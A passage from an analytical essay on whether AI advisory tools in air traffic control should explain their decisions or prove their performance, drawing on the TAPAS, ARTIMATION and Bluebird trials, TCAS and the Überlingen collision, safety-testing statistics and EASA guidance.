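| Days or hours ahead | Minutes to hours | Good until the flights depart | Planners, control rooms, airlines | Summaries, comparisons of plans, details of single flights |
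| Minutes ahead | About a minute | Fair, at the cost of another instruction | One controller, the pilots, sometimes the next sector | A predicted distance or one line of text |
| Seconds ahead | Almost none | Poor | The pilot | None beyond the instruction; pilots learn the reasons in training |
| Afterwards | Hours or days | None, but people can change the tool or the training | Investigators, instructors, managers | A replay of each step |

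Planners have time to read explanations, but they also have time to fix most of their mistakes. If tomorrow's plan delays the wrong flight, someone can change it in the morning, whereas a wrong turn given to an aircraft in flight may leave only a minute or two to correct it. The number of people a plan involves is probably a better reason to explain it than the time planners have to read, since an airline whose flight has to wait will want to know why.

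A planner may also have hours before the event but little time for each decision. Spending 30 seconds on the explanation for each of 250 delayed flights would take more than two hours.

### Planning tomorrow's traffic

TAPAS, an EU-funded project, tried AI tools at two of these stages. Staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic control provider, tested one tool for planning the next day's traffic and another for resolving conflicts, each at three levels of automation. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe both tools in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. At levels 1 and 2, the system gives increasing support, but a person starts every action. At level 3, according to CORDIS, the system carries out its own decisions and the person only monitors it.

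The planning tool looks for hotspots, which are sectors where planned traffic exceeds 110 per cent of capacity. If the sector that A and B will cross can handle 40 flights an hour, and 46 are due to enter it between nine and ten tomorrow, planned traffic is at 115 per cent of capacity. The tool would then delay some flights on the ground or restrict them to lower levels. It deals with every hotspot at once, whereas planners today work on one sector at a time. However, it changes only the flights, while planners can also add capacity by dividing the airspace differently.

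It does this by treating each flight as a separate decision-maker in a simulation of the whole day. In every 10-minute step, a neural network adds between 0 and 10 minutes to each flight's delay, up to a set maximum. Nobody can read the reasons from the network, so a second program imitates its decisions with a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The tree gives the planner arguments for a flight's delay and for the alternative. It explains the decisions after the fact, so it may not match the network in every case, a weakness that Ghassemi and colleagues described in medicine.

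The trial lasted three days, the first for training, and used some of Madrid's busiest traffic from 2019. The planners found the tools useful and the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. They also thought there was too much information. The tool could show how the solution had developed at each of the day's 144 ten-minute steps, which for 1,000 flights could mean up to 144,000 small decisions. The planners said they would not look at this detail during operations, but that it would probably be useful for training and for certifying the tool.

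Planners wanted to see the effect on each sector, including the delay saved and the number of flights affected. For the example, the screen might show "Demand falls from 46 flights to 40. Six flights wait a total of 95 minutes. Demand in the next sector rises from 36 flights to 38." These are predicted results, and a planner could check them with separate software without learning how the network chose the six flights. Planners also wanted to be able to trace a solution from the totals down to single flights.

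The planners were concerned that the tool should not favour one airline or country over another, and totals cannot settle this. They accepted its new way of working provided that the "game rules" were fair. As with the AI that put higher aircraft first, a record kept over many days of who waited would test fairness better than a reason for each delay.

At level 2 the planners could only accept or reject the whole solution, even if it covered several sectors. This limits how much an explanation can help, because a planner who learns that the tool has delayed one flight for a bad reason must either reject the entire plan or accept that delay.

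For level 3, the planners thought the tool would not need to explain much. They said it had to be effective, and that trust would come from continued use. They already rely on CASA, an algorithm that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses to allocate delays to flights automatically. Planners trust CASA because it solves the imbalances, although it is a black box to them. This does not fit the hypothesis well, since people with plenty of time to read explanations were content with performance. However, CASA only works out the delays that follow from a restriction, while the new tool also chooses the restrictions.

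### Resolving conflicts ten minutes ahead

Several months later, controllers tested the second TAPAS tool for three days on two high-altitude sectors near Madrid. It looked 10 minutes ahead for conflicts and updated its advice every 30 seconds. For each conflict, it listed the aircraft involved, the time and distance of their closest approach, a severity score, any earlier instruction that had caused the conflict, and a ranking of possible solutions. It had no separate program for explanations.

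The controllers understood the conflicts and proposals quickly. They had little use for a three-dimensional picture because it showed them nothing that the radar did not. By default, they mostly wanted brief information: which flights were involved, how long they had, the CPA, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its route. They preferred to see one solution, with others available if they looked for them. The tool first appeared on a second screen, and they found it much more useful after the team moved it onto the radar display, where they could use it without looking away from the traffic.

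When the controllers disagreed with a solution, they still tended to accept it if it worked. (In MUFASA, by contrast, controllers accepted only 57 per cent of their colleagues' workable solutions.) Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they had little time and could usually read the situation from experience. They objected when the tool ignored basic facts, such as the highest level an aircraft can reach. That complaint was about the quality of the advice, and an explanation for an impossible climb would hardly have satisfied them.

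### The missing comparison

Valle and colleagues conclude that people need different amounts of explanation at different stages, and that accurate solutions matter more than explanations in conflict resolution. They also think seeing the effect of a solution beforehand builds more trust than explanations do. These conclusions may be right, but TAPAS had no condition without explanations. The team varied the level of automation and gathered people's views through questionnaires, observation and debriefings. The trials therefore cannot show that explanations helped the planners, or that the controllers were no worse off with fewer.

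The two trials also cannot show that the groups wanted different things because one had more time. The designers gave only the planners a program for explanations, partly because they expected controllers to have no time for one. The stakes also differed. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* describes planning as non-safety-critical and conflict resolution as safety-critical. Either difference could explain what the groups wanted, and Valle and colleagues do not say how many people were in each group.

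Even the comparison between levels of automation is unbalanced. Level 1 was supposed to match current practice, but the planners did not have CASA and had to work out the delays by hand. They had less automation than in their normal jobs, which may have made the higher levels look better.

A fairer test would give the same planners a set of plans, some with deliberate flaws, and vary both whether they get explanations and how much time they have. If, for example, planners with an hour per plan found 50 per cent of the flaws without explanations and 70 per cent with them, but with five minutes found 40 and 45 per cent, explanations would add 20 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. That 15-point difference would support the hypothesis. If explanations added 5 points in both cases, the time available would not affect how much they help.

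An observation from TAPAS suggests that people's need for explanation may depend more on their experience with a tool than on how far ahead they work. People wanted explanations while they were learning to use the tools, but once they understood the approach they did not look into it much further. This seems to have been as true of planners as of controllers. José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated TAPAS, told CORDIS that the AI's decisions were like chess moves, in that some were obvious and others needed a lot of explanation. Past a certain point, he said, explanations become too complex to add anything and users have to trust the logic.

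### Enough time, but the wrong explanation

ARTIMATION, the project that tested the heat map and the storyboard, also built a tool for work with less time pressure. The tool predicted take-off delays, which affect how many flights a sector will have to handle. According to CORDIS, the team trained it on real data from Eurocontrol and tested it offline with nine participants. They explained its predictions with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result.

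To use invented figures, an explanation of this kind might show that a typical flight is 5 minutes late, and that this flight's late inbound aircraft adds 9 minutes, the time of day adds 6 and good weather subtracts 2, for a prediction of 18 minutes. Even if these numbers accurately reflect the model, the person reading them cannot change the time of day. It might help her more to know that the flight will now enter the sector during its busiest quarter of an hour, or that the estimate will improve once the inbound aircraft lands. The ARTIMATION team reported that its methods imitated the models successfully, but that controllers preferred an explanation designed around the user. The sample was small and the finding was again about preference, but it fits what the planners in TAPAS said. Extra time gave people a chance to read an explanation, but it did not make the content relevant to their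 work.

The German Aerospace Center, which is developing an AI assistant for controllers, looked at a wider range of work. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles on what people need from AI and found that most methods for explaining single predictions give far more detail than users require. People generally understand a contrast better, such as why the tool chose one result over another. That suggests letting planners compare two complete plans, as the TAPAS tool did, before offering the decision tree for any one flight.

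Evidence from slower work outside aviation gives the hypothesis mixed support. In one article reviewed by Theis and colleagues, criminal investigators wanted a clear understanding of an AI's data, processes and limits before continuing an investigation. Investigators have time to read, and they have to persuade other people of their conclusions. The reviewers at MIT Solve also did slower work, judging written applications, but when GPT-4 gave reasons they followed it more and their decisions were no better.

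Another study in the review covered autonomous boats and ships. Developers, engineers and expert users wanted information about the models and the training data. Operators and crew wanted to know what the vessel was doing, what it would do next, and when they should take over. Passengers wanted confirmation that it could detect and avoid other objects. As the hypothesis predicts, the people who would study the system away from the water wanted the most detail about how it worked. But the three groups also had different roles. Passengers would have little use for the training data even if they had time to study it, so the differences may have more to do with responsibility than with time.

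### Learning from the tool before and after a shift

Training has an advantage over planning because people can use the same explanation many times. If half an hour spent learning a tool's rules saves a controller 10 seconds of puzzlement per advisory, the controller recovers that time after 180 advisories. Hurter and colleagues report that controllers in ARTIMATION's debriefings suggested trainees could start with the fuller displays, see how the algorithm works, and then move to plainer ones for live traffic. The controllers also said that people have to develop trust during training, briefings or debriefings.

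They disagreed about which display would be best for training. Two also warned against introducing such tools too early, because trainees might copy the AI's strategies before developing their own. A controller who learned to solve conflicts as the AI does could later be less able to notice a bad advisory.

The effect of an explanation may also depend on the user's experience. Theis and colleagues cite research in which information about causes helped people with unfamiliar decisions, but made people who already knew the subject less confident and less accurate. If this applies to air traffic control, the same explanation could help a trainee but distract her instructor. Designers would then have a reason to remove explanations as users gain experience, even where users have plenty of time to read them.

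Mallard, the research system that sorts conflicts into classes and tries solutions in a set order, has different displays for study and for live work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a history that users can replay step by step. For each conflict, it shows the class, the chosen solution and the resulting changes to the aircraft's plans. An instructor could use it to see why the program turned aircraft A when a trainee expected it to turn aircraft B. Because Mallard works by explicit rules, the history records the actual steps that led to a decision, whereas the decision tree in TAPAS only imitates such steps.

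Mallard stops searching as soon as it finds a plan that is safe for every aircraft, so it may never try a later option on its list, even one that would have shortened a flight. If a controller asks why it did not use that option, the history will show only that Mallard had already found a plan that worked. That is useful to a developer who wants to reorder the list, but the controller would need to simulate her own solution to find out whether it would have been better.

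After an incident, investigators have time to go through such a record. The program makes the record during the event, so it is also better evidence than an explanation generated afterwards, which a program might produce to fit the outcome.

### Reasons on request

A "why" button is meant to give reasons to those who want them without slowing down everyone else. During live work, Mallard's proposed display shows the planned paths, the points where aircraft will need instructions, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. The fuller views stay hidden unless the controller asks for them. Its designers have built prototypes of both kinds of display but have not yet tested how well either works for controllers.

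Giving explanations only on demand could save a lot of time. If an explanation takes 15 seconds to read, reading one for each of 100 advisories takes 25 minutes, while reading them only for the ten that look odd takes two and a half. But a controller will ask for an explanation only when something makes her suspicious, so on-demand explanations offer the least protection against the most dangerous advice, which is wrong but looks sensible. A predicted CPA that is always on the screen would at least show her when a turn would bring the aircraft too close.

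Another approach is to choose for the controller when she receives information. Theis and colleagues recommend giving it when there are no conflicts and the workload is lower, though they cite only one source. This timing suits some kinds of information better than others. Once B has passed A, an explanation of B's turn can teach the controller about the tool, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to accept the turn. A warning before the busy period that the tool's suggested turns have been less accurate near thunderstorms could still affect her decisions an hour later.

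The ARTIMATION team developed a brain-computer interface that, according to CORDIS, can switch between levels of transparency depending on the user's workload, stress and acceptance. A busy controller would not have to press anything. But the screen might change when she is under most strain, and might remove a figure she was relying on. Cocchioni and colleagues propose letting controllers decide what they see and when. This seems safer, and a controller could make most of those choices before her shift.

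### When the supervisor has to take over

At a high level of automation, the person in charge may have nothing to decide for long periods and then have to take over at short notice. She won't have time then to learn how the system works, so she has to understand it beforehand. Advocates of explanation can fairly argue that she needs to know more in advance when she does less from minute to minute. She can learn this in training, so the argument is compatible with plain displays in live control.

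The controllers in TAPAS were divided about level 3 for conflict resolution. They worried that someone who only monitors will gradually lose the skill to take over. They wanted a warning when the system was malfunctioning and enough training to regain control. When the project team tested this by making the tool malfunction, the controller noticed and resolved the remaining conflicts in every run.

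Valle and colleagues give this success little weight because the participants were well-trained controllers. They had also been monitoring the tool for only a few days. The number of runs also matters, but the paper does not give it. If there were ten, a controller who fails to take over one time in four would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding in all of them.

Explanations can help with only part of this problem. A supervisor who knows that a tool mishandles slow climbs can watch closely at those times. Theis and colleagues also found that telling users beforehand about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance, though greater acceptance does not ensure that they will take over in time. To resolve five conflicts by hand after months of monitoring, the supervisor needs recent practice, which an explanation of the AI's reasoning cannot provide.

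Showing reasons may also help during the handover itself. If Mallard cannot find a safe plan within its search limit, it moves the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller, who may then waste time trying solutions it has already ruled out. A short list would help: "B left: too close to C. B down: level occupied. A left: conflict in the next sector." Whether she has time to read it depends on how early the alert comes. Mallard simulates up to an hour ahead, and one example in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* shows a conflict about 13 minutes away. With that much warning she could read the list and check it on her radar, but with one minute left she would be better off with two free levels and the instructions to reach them.

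## How can a system be shown to work without explaining itself?

A controller with one minute left may do better with a bare instruction than with reasons, and pilots with even less time already get such instructions. When two airliners are about half a minute from a possible collision, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb or descend without giving a reason. Pilots obey because other people have tested the system, their training prepares them for it, and the rules require it. People who think controllers should accept an AI's solutions on proven performance can cite TCAS as a precedent.

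### Instructions without reasons

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes its two kinds of alert (ACAS is the general name for such systems). A traffic advisory typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should only look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should start following it within 5 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

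The cockpit display marks the threatening aircraft and shows which vertical speeds to avoid, but not why the system chose a climb over a descent. EUROCONTROL's guide says that pilots "cannot (and should not)" judge at the time whether an advisory is necessary. Their traffic display may show another aircraft's direction wrong by up to 30 degrees, and it does not show what controllers have told other crews. In Europe, more than two thirds of resolution advisories come while the aircraft still have their normal separation. A pilot who followed only the advisories that seemed necessary might ignore many of them.

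Pilots do not always follow advisories, even when a rule requires it. In radar recordings, they had correctly followed only 55 per cent of initial advisories after 8 seconds. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Pilots ignore or oppose an advisory mainly because they misread or mishear it, give priority to a controller, or rely on their own judgement of the traffic.

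### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their tracks crossed at a right angle, like those of A and B. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the official German investigation, reconstructs what happened.

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and for a third at another workstation while his colleague rested. Technical work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen, and a telephone fault distracted him. He noticed the conflict at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

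| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb. The crew starts to descend | TCAS: descend. The crew complies about two seconds later |
| 33 | Copilot points out the order to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
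| 22 | | TCAS: increase descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: increase climb | |

All 71 people died. BFU found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction and concluded that the Boeing crew had reacted correctly. It named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the staffing of the control centre and contradictory rules about TCAS. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew had completed TCAS training but could not practise in simulators, which lacked the equipment.

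The accident shows that a working system cannot protect two aircraft if one crew acts against it. This supports the rule to comply, as does the Boeing crew's correct response, which required no reasons. But BFU also pointed out that the Tupolev crew's decision did not take into account that the two aircraft receive complementary advisories. If the pilots had kept in mind that their advisory to climb meant the Boeing was being told to descend, they would have had a strong reason not to descend. Advocates of explanation can fairly say that the crew lacked a reason, though simulator practice could have taught them this one long before the flight.

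The controller gave a reason with his instruction, saying "I have crossing traffic". BFU thought this showed the crew that he had understood the situation and decided how to solve it. They followed his order over the one that came without a reason, so the explanation may have helped persuade them to do the wrong thing. But his order also came first, and their manual seemed to give him priority, so the accident cannot show how much the reason mattered.

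The danger was known before the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), already in preparation at the time, described an earlier event in which a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory. Just after the accident, according to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL sent out advice on what to do in such cases, along with the technical reasons and the logic. A later update covered advisories that can seem illogical. Pilots received these explanations on the ground, and the instruction in the cockpit still came without one.

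TCAS is an imperfect precedent for an AI that advises controllers. Under TCAS, each crew makes the other's manoeuvre safe by complying, whereas a controller who rejects a suggested turn can usually find another solution. Pilots have no time to hear the logic of TCAS explained, but engineers can read and explain it, which they may not be able to do with a neural network.

### How many successes are enough?

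Suppose each advisory has the same probability f of being unsafe, and that failures are independent of one another. The probability of n safe advisories in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which so long a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 cases in total. This standard is not very demanding, because a control centre that used 500 advisories a day could still have an unsafe one every 20 days.

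Developers have to simulate cases for a collision-avoidance system because real flights could not supply enough of them. EUROCONTROL's guide gives a rate of about three and a half resolution advisories a day in core European airspace, so collecting 30,000 would take more than 23 years.

EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) describes tests of ACAS Xa, a newer system, in simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. A statistical model generated the encounters from more than 12 million hours of real radar data. The researchers ran them with ACAS Xa and again with TCAS, and two other organisations analysed samples with their own simulators. ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS when pilots followed its advisories, and about 47 per cent safer when one pilot did not follow them.

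A system that performs better on average can still perform worse in some conditions. TCAS was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The simulated pilots responded either in a standard way or not at all, while real pilots sometimes respond weakly or in the wrong direction. The team recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, partly because the simulated encounters might not cover risks in future traffic.

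### An exam for AI agents

Project Bluebird, a British research programme, tests AI agents on the ordinary control of a sector of airspace. Carvell and colleagues adapted a five-month course that NATS gives to new trainees. They spent a year working with controllers and instructors to decide which of the course's objectives a machine could reasonably attempt. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector. Developers could run about 30 practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises were hidden from the agents, as they are from human trainees.

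The rule-based agent Hawk and the optimising agent Falcon each controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watched, graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and gave written reasons for each grade. A certified assessor then considered each agent's reports together and decided whether it was satisfactory in each area. There was no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error would probably not fail an agent, but a pattern of errors might, and one safety error could severely reduce a grade. The exam did not cover radio communication or human factors such as resilience after mistakes.

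Neither agent passed, although the assessor's comments said that both had kept aircraft separated throughout. A count of losses of separation would have given them a perfect score, but three exercises without a loss are very weak evidence. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent, so the agents could have been losing separation in more than half of all such exercises. The assessor learned far more from the same runs by judging how the agents controlled the traffic. The comments on Hawk listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

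Expert judgement has its own bias, because instructors may mark down a safe solution for being unfamiliar. Falcon got a lower grade than Hawk for controlling partly because it searched for optimised paths instead of using the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn. Those methods may make traffic easier for a colleague to understand and take over, so the lower grade could be fair, but it does not directly measure danger.

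The instructors agreed fairly well with one another, and they graded the machines at least about as consistently as they graded human trainees. Carvell and colleagues also checked the simulator by feeding it real trainees' instructions. Depending on the exercise, 92 to 100 per cent of aircraft stayed, on average, within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths.

Hawk's improvement between its two exams is harder to judge. After the first exam, the assessor reported that three aircraft had missed their exit levels. The developers revised the program, and in the second exam every aircraft reached its level. But both exams seem to have used the same three exercises. If so, the feedback revealed some of the hidden test to the developers, and new exercises would have given better evidence that Hawk had improved in general.

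The course is also only the start of a controller's training. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) states that using such agents on live traffic would require substantial further validation and regulatory work. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) report that qualified controllers in the UK must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation. They found that controllers rely on this system of training and validation when they work with a colleague they do not know well.

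An AI agent that passed the same exam would deserve less confidence than a human who did. Examiners can infer a lot about human trainees from a few exercises because trainees tend to make familiar kinds of mistakes. An AI might handle every exercise well and then fail in a situation that no trainee would find difficult.

### A track record in service

People who work with a tool gather another kind of evidence once it is in use. Procter and Rouncefield (2025) describe how controllers do this. The researchers talked to controllers, watched them work, observed simulator training and spoke to instructors at a training college. They argue that trust in a tool has "contours", meaning that a controller trusts it in some circumstances and checks it in others.

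Controllers build up this knowledge together. They work shifts in fixed groups called watches, and one described observing colleagues and discussing why they used certain levels or shortcuts. Different watches use the same tools in somewhat different ways. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect to be useful, provided that controllers can recognise when it is unreliable. On this view, a track record should show where the tool fails, rather than just how often.

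This works well for errors that are common, easy to notice and harmless, such as false warnings around a climbing aircraft. It works less well for rare, dangerous errors. Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI's advisories is unsafe, and a controller receives 20 advisories on each of 180 shifts a year. She would see an unsafe advisory about once every three years. A watch of 30 such controllers would see about 11 a year, but could learn from them only if its members recognised the errors and told each other.

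A good service record is also partly due to the controllers. If they reject or change 2 per cent of advisories, the safe flights that follow are not evidence that those advisories were safe. Before giving the tool more independence, its operator would need to simulate what would have happened if the controllers had accepted those advisories unchanged.

Procter and Rouncefield nevertheless call for explainable AI, so that controllers can connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that produce it. Their discussions don't establish this need, because the controllers had learned the weaknesses of their current tools largely through experience. But an AI's errors may follow a less obvious pattern than false warnings around climbing aircraft, and learning that pattern through experience alone could then be slow and dangerous.

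### Storms, new traffic and updates

The 3/n calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If 1 per cent of 30,000 failure-free cases involved thunderstorms, testers have seen only 300 such cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate in storms is 1 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent overall. Testers can reduce this problem by including many more storms than controllers would meet in ordinary work, but they can do this only for dangers they have thought of.

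Changes in traffic or weather can make a system less safe even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a system fails in 1 in 100,000 cases in ordinary conditions and 1 in 200 in storms. If 1 per cent of cases occur in storms, the system will fail about 0.6 times in every 10,000 cases. If a new route takes more aircraft through storms and the share rises to 5 per cent, it will fail about 2.6 times.

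The cases must also be independent. Airlines fly many of the same routes at the same times every day, so 30,000 conflicts from one sector may include many near-copies. If there were only 3,000 different situations, each occurring ten times, the bound would be about 1 in 1,000.

After a software update, the old evidence may no longer apply. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes an update that changed how TCAS reverses an advisory during an encounter. The change was "transparent to flight crews", meaning that they would not notice it, but it could alter which way their aircraft went. Pilots could not have evaluated it from their experience of the earlier version. ACAS Xa, a larger change, went through the new simulations described above, and the European Union (2025) now accepts either system.

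Developers may update an AI much more often. If they retrain it every month and it gives 500 advisories a day, each version will produce about 15,000 cases. Even if all are safe, the upper bound on that version's rate of unsafe advice is 1 in 5,000. Rerunning old cases on the new version helps, but the more developers use the results to improve the program, the less those cases show about how it will handle new ones. Developers need to keep some cases out of development and replace them once they have used the results to make changes.

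### Checking each solution

A separate program could check each advisory before the controller sees it, so the controller would not have to rely only on the system's past performance. The program would follow the proposed path, recompute the distance to every other aircraft at short intervals, and flag any advisory that broke the separation minimum. This check would not depend on how the AI found the solution.

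The check should also cover ways the real flight might differ from the plan. The table does this for B's 10-degree left turn, using the same speeds and positions as before and assuming no wind.

| What happens | Closest point of approach |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as planned | 8.0 miles |
| B turns one minute late | 7.0 miles |
| A flies 20 knots slower than planned | 6.9 miles |
| Both of these | 5.9 miles |
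| Both of these, and B flies 20 knots faster than planned | 4.9 miles |

The turn is safe if any one of these problems occurs alone, but not if all three occur together. A controller could then watch the speeds or ask for a slightly larger turn. This is close to what the Bluebird assessor meant by ensuring separation.

An independent check can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose that 3,000 clean cases show that the AI proposes an unsafe turn less than once in 1,000 times. Testers then write 300 unsafe turns on purpose, and the checking program catches them all, so it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the two programs fail independently, an unsafe turn will get past both less than once in 100,000 times. Showing this by testing the AI alone would take about 300,000 clean cases. (The combined figure is a little less certain, because either of the two bounds could be wrong.)

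Much depends on the word "independently". If one unsafe turn in ten results from bad data that both programs use, such as a wrong wind forecast, the check will miss all of those. Unsafe turns will then get through at a rate of up to

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/100) ≈ 1/9,200

That is about 11 times as often as if the failures were independent. A checking program should therefore use different data where possible, as TCAS does when it measures the distance to the other aircraft itself. Controllers already do something similar when they compare one tool with another.

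Independent safeguards can conflict. At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS gave the Tupolev crew opposite instructions for avoiding the collision. If a checking program rejects a turn suggested by an AI, the controller needs to know beforehand whether the program or the AI takes priority. One solution is to show her only turns that have passed the check, though she would have to find her own when a turn is rejected.

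### Explanations for testers

Random testing can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in 1 of every 50,000 cases, 30,000 tests have a 55 per cent chance of missing it. Someone who can see how the program works might find it without waiting for a failure. For instance, a tester who learned that a program used an old wind forecast could create hundreds of cases in which the wind had just changed.

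EUROCONTROL's guide describes a fault that engineers could explain because they could read the system's logic. TCAS was giving unnecessary advisories to some aircraft approaching parallel runways, typically about a mile apart horizontally and 600 feet vertically. The system estimates the time to a collision from the distance between two aircraft and how fast it is shrinking. When they are going to pass some distance apart, the distance shrinks more slowly near the end, so the estimated time can rise even while they are still getting closer. TCAS stops the estimate from rising in case one aircraft suddenly turns towards the other. This precaution is useful in most places but can cause false alarms on parallel approaches.

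A list of past advisories would have shown where these alarms happened, but not that they resulted from protecting against a late turn. But the explanation came after pilots had reported the problem, so it shows how reasons help engineers diagnose a fault, not that reasons would have helped them find it before deployment.

In the Bluebird trials, people provided the explanations that guided repairs. The assessor wrote that Hawk had short-term plans but did not always seem to consider the wider situation. Its developers changed its logic to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning was satisfactory in the next exam. Hawk's explicit rules may have made this easier, but Carvell and colleagues report no second exam for Falcon, so their results do not show whether an optimising program is harder to correct. The earlier transparency study adds a little evidence,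 since Hawk's display revealed that it was treating a speed difference of only 12 knots as a problem.

Explanations that would mislead a busy controller are less dangerous in a laboratory, because testers have time to check them. If a program's explanation for a left turn is the wind, testers can change the wind and see whether the turn changes. The greater risk is that testers will find an explanation sensible and stop testing too soon.

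Researchers could directly measure how much explanations help testers. They could plant known faults in several copies of an agent and give two groups of testers the same number of hours to find them, but show the agent's explanations to only one group. If that group found more faults, explanations would have proved useful for safety, even if controllers never saw them during a shift.

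## Do regulators ask for explanation or for proof of performance?

Regulators ask for both, but for different audiences. Developers have to prove to the authorities that a system works. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators get the most detailed explanations, while controllers get shorter ones that suit their task and the time they have.

### Two kinds of explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, in appropriate detail and at an appropriate time.

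Read literally, this definition excludes a predicted CPA, because it does not describe how the AI chose a turn. But EASA also calls an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision is appropriate. "CPA 8.0 miles" helps with that more than many accounts of an AI's reasoning do, so a developer could argue that it counts as an explanation.

EASA distinguishes operational explainability, for users such as pilots and controllers, from development and post-operational explainability, for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The specialists need explanations to find the model's limits, biases and errors, while users need them to build trust, anticipate what the AI will do and understand its decisions. EASA assigns finding errors only to the specialists, which fits the experiments in which users failed to notice wrong advice. But if a controller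 is also supposed to judge whether a turn is appropriate, EASA still relies on her to catch some of the AI's mistakes.

### What the controller should see

For each output that matters to the user's task, the developer has to work out what explanation the user needs. The explanation must be clear and valid, and users should be able to ask for more detail. EASA suggests the explanation could include the AI's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-off between risk and cost, and the sources of its data. For aircraft B, a controller might learn that the AI's goal was for B to pass behind A and that it used the latest wind forecast.

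The right amount of detail depends on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. EASA expects users who trust the system to accept less detail and users who distrust it to ask for more. That is plausible, but a display that followed this pattern would give the least detail to the users most likely to accept bad advice. In the same paper, EASA also asks developers to ensure that the system creates no risk of overreliance, and it is hard to see how they could do that while giving trusting users less detail.

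EASA's advice on timing is also hard to apply to tactical control. EASA says that the more information concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the AI's decision or action, but also that users neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. A turn to resolve a conflict within minutes can be both tactical and time-critical, so both pieces of advice apply. Part of the answer may be what EASA calls "latent explainability", the knowledge that users gain in training and later use to work out why the AI did something.

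Some requirements that EASA lists under explainability would satisfy people who care only about performance. The system must be able to indicate how confident it is in its output and monitor whether current conditions are within the range its developers designed it for. If they designed it for winds of up to 100 knots and the wind is now 130, the controller should get a warning in time to act on it, and her training should have covered what to do.

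### More authority, more explanation

EASA varies the explanation that users need with the authority that the AI has.

| Level | Who does what | Explanation for the user during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI supplies or analyses information | No more than existing tools give |
| 1B | The AI helps with a decision; the person decides and acts | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The AI can also act, within a set division of tasks and under the person's oversight | Enough to cooperate, without too much mental effort |
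| 2B | The AI and the person work out a strategy together | Enough to negotiate and argue |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts; the person can override it | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B | The AI works without a user | None |

The advisory for B is at Level 1B if the controller herself decides whether to accept it and instructs the pilot. EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A, where the system could carry out some actions itself.

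At Level 2B, explanation comes close to persuasion. EASA says that in a complex situation the AI should recognise when the user's strategy is not the best one and propose a better one "through argumentation", because people under stress can fixate on one solution. An AI that argues well could help such a person, but it could also talk a controller out of a correct solution, much as GPT-4's rationales swayed reviewers at MIT Solve. EASA requires the AI to accept a refusal, which preserves the controller's authority but doesn't help her judge whether the AI's argument is right.

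EASA expects the specialists to need explanation at every level, even Level 3B, and expects that need to vary mainly with how much harm a failure could do.

### Proof comes first

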